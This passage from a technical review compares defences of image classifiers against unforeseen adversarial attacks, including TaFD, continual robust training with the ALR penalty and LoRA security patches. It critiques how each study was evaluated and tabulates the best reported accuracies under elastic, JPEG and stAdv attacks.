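Averaged over all five attacks, TaFD scores 4.3 to 10.7 points higher than the next-best defence, depending on the dataset and network, so it seems to balance the attacks better. But it was trained on all five, so none was unseen. Xie and colleagues did not run a JPEG attack. TaFD would have to assign a JPEG-attacked image to one of its existing domains, and it is hard to predict how the weights reserved for, say, L∞ noise would handle it.

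The evaluation also has two gaps. First, Xie and colleagues ran the L∞ and L2 attacks for 100 steps but left the others, including stAdv, at their training settings, which used ten steps. Second, their adaptive test used an attacker who tries to fool the domain classifier and the main classifier together. This attacker drove the domain classifier's accuracy to near zero under some attacks, but did no better against the main classifier than an ordinary attack. Xie and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness, but an attacker would drop a second goal that gets in the way, so the experiment mainly shows that combining the two goals in this way makes a poor attack. A stronger test would fix the route through each domain in turn, optimise the image for that route, and keep the images that fool the complete system. It should also include stAdv, which the adaptive test left out.

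### Adapting the model after an attack appears

If no defence covers every future attack, a defender can plan to update the model quickly. Dai and colleagues state this as a target with two limits on the model's loss under the worst known attack. The loss may rise to the higher limit for a fixed period after a new attack becomes known, but must then be back below the lower limit.

Their method, continual robust training, starts with adversarial training on one attack and then fine-tunes for ten epochs whenever another appears. Simple fine-tuning on the newest attack makes the model forget earlier ones. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies under L2 and stAdv attacks after each stage, without and with the ALR penalty:

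| Latest training attack | L2, no penalty | stAdv, no penalty | L2, ALR | stAdv, ALR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 69.7 | 2.1 | 69.8 | 48.2 |
| stAdv | 45.5 | 54.5 | 62.2 | 61.5 |
| L∞ | 70.5 | 11.2 | 69.2 | 47.3 |
| ReColor (colour shifts) | 66.5 | 3.9 | 61.6 | 25.8 |

Without the ALR penalty, the model gains 52 points of accuracy against warps in the second stage and loses nearly all of them by the fourth. ALR slows the forgetting but doesn't stop it. Training on old attacks again works much better. A rule that Croce and Hein proposed for norm attacks chooses one known attack for each batch, with a probability proportional to the model's recent error on it. If the error is 60% under stAdv and 30% under L2, the rule chooses stAdv for about two batches out of three. Combined with ALR, this rule left stAdv accuracy at 58.5% after the last stage.

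Total training took about 27 hours, compared with 61 hours for training from scratch on the worst of the four attacks for each image. Nearly two-thirds of the 27 hours went into the first stage, before any new attack was added, and each update took around three hours. But when the attacker picks the worst of the four attacks, the adapted model keeps 34.9% accuracy, compared with 37.4% for the model trained from scratch. Training from scratch also did better overall on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

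Neddo, Atindama and colleagues (2025), in *Elytra*, make the updates smaller still. They freeze the network and train a "security patch" for each new attack using low-rank adaptation, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix. For a 768 by 768 matrix, a rank-8 patch has 12,288 trainable parameters instead of 589,824. On traffic signs, the patches cut the number of trained parameters by 99.7% and raised accuracy on attacked images by up to 24.09%. The tests covered pixel attacks and adversarial stickers, but not elastic or JPEG attacks.

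The patch also trains on attacks computed against the unpatched network, whereas ordinary adversarial training recomputes them at every step. A patch can therefore learn to recognise the attacked images it trained on and still fail when an attacker computes new gradients through the patched network. Anyone using such patches against warps should rerun the elastic attack on the patched network before trusting the gain.

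Adaptation does not protect the first victims of a new attack. Someone must notice the attack, obtain examples or code, and retrain the model, which has only its initial resistance until then. The first row of the table is therefore the relevant one for unforeseen attacks, and there the penalty raised the figure from 2.1% to 48.2%.

### The best results without training on warps or JPEG

The table below lists the highest accuracy these studies report for each test among models trained on neither warps nor JPEG changes. It leaves out DINOv2 because its elastic score of 42.6% comes from a search that failed badly on the same network under L∞ attacks.

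| Test | Best model | Accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic, ImageNet, medium 2023 size | ConvNeXt-V2-huge, pretrained | 42.5 | 86.3 |
| JPEG, ImageNet, medium 2023 size | ViT-base, L∞-trained at 4/255 | 52.6 | 76.8 |
| Elastic, CIFAR-10, medium 2023 size | L∞ training with variation regularisation | 52.0 | 82.6 |
| JPEG, CIFAR-10, medium 2023 size | L2 training with ALR | 66.8 | 89.6 |
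| stAdv, CIFAR-10 | PAT with AlexNet | 64.5 | 71.6 |
| stAdv, ImageNet-100 | PAT with its own network | 51.3 | 72.6 |
| JPEG, ImageNet-100, medium size of Laidlaw and colleagues | L2 training | 56.6 | 75.3 |

Specialised defences have a clear lead only on stAdv. On the CIFAR-10 elastic and JPEG tests, the best penalties score 1.0 and 2.6 points higher than plain norm training, but a different random seed might produce gains of that size. In the other three rows, ordinary pretraining or ordinary norm training scores highest. Perceptual training has no published elastic score on full ImageNet, and PixMix and learned noise have only averages, so existing models may beat some of these top scores once someone tests them on each attack separately.
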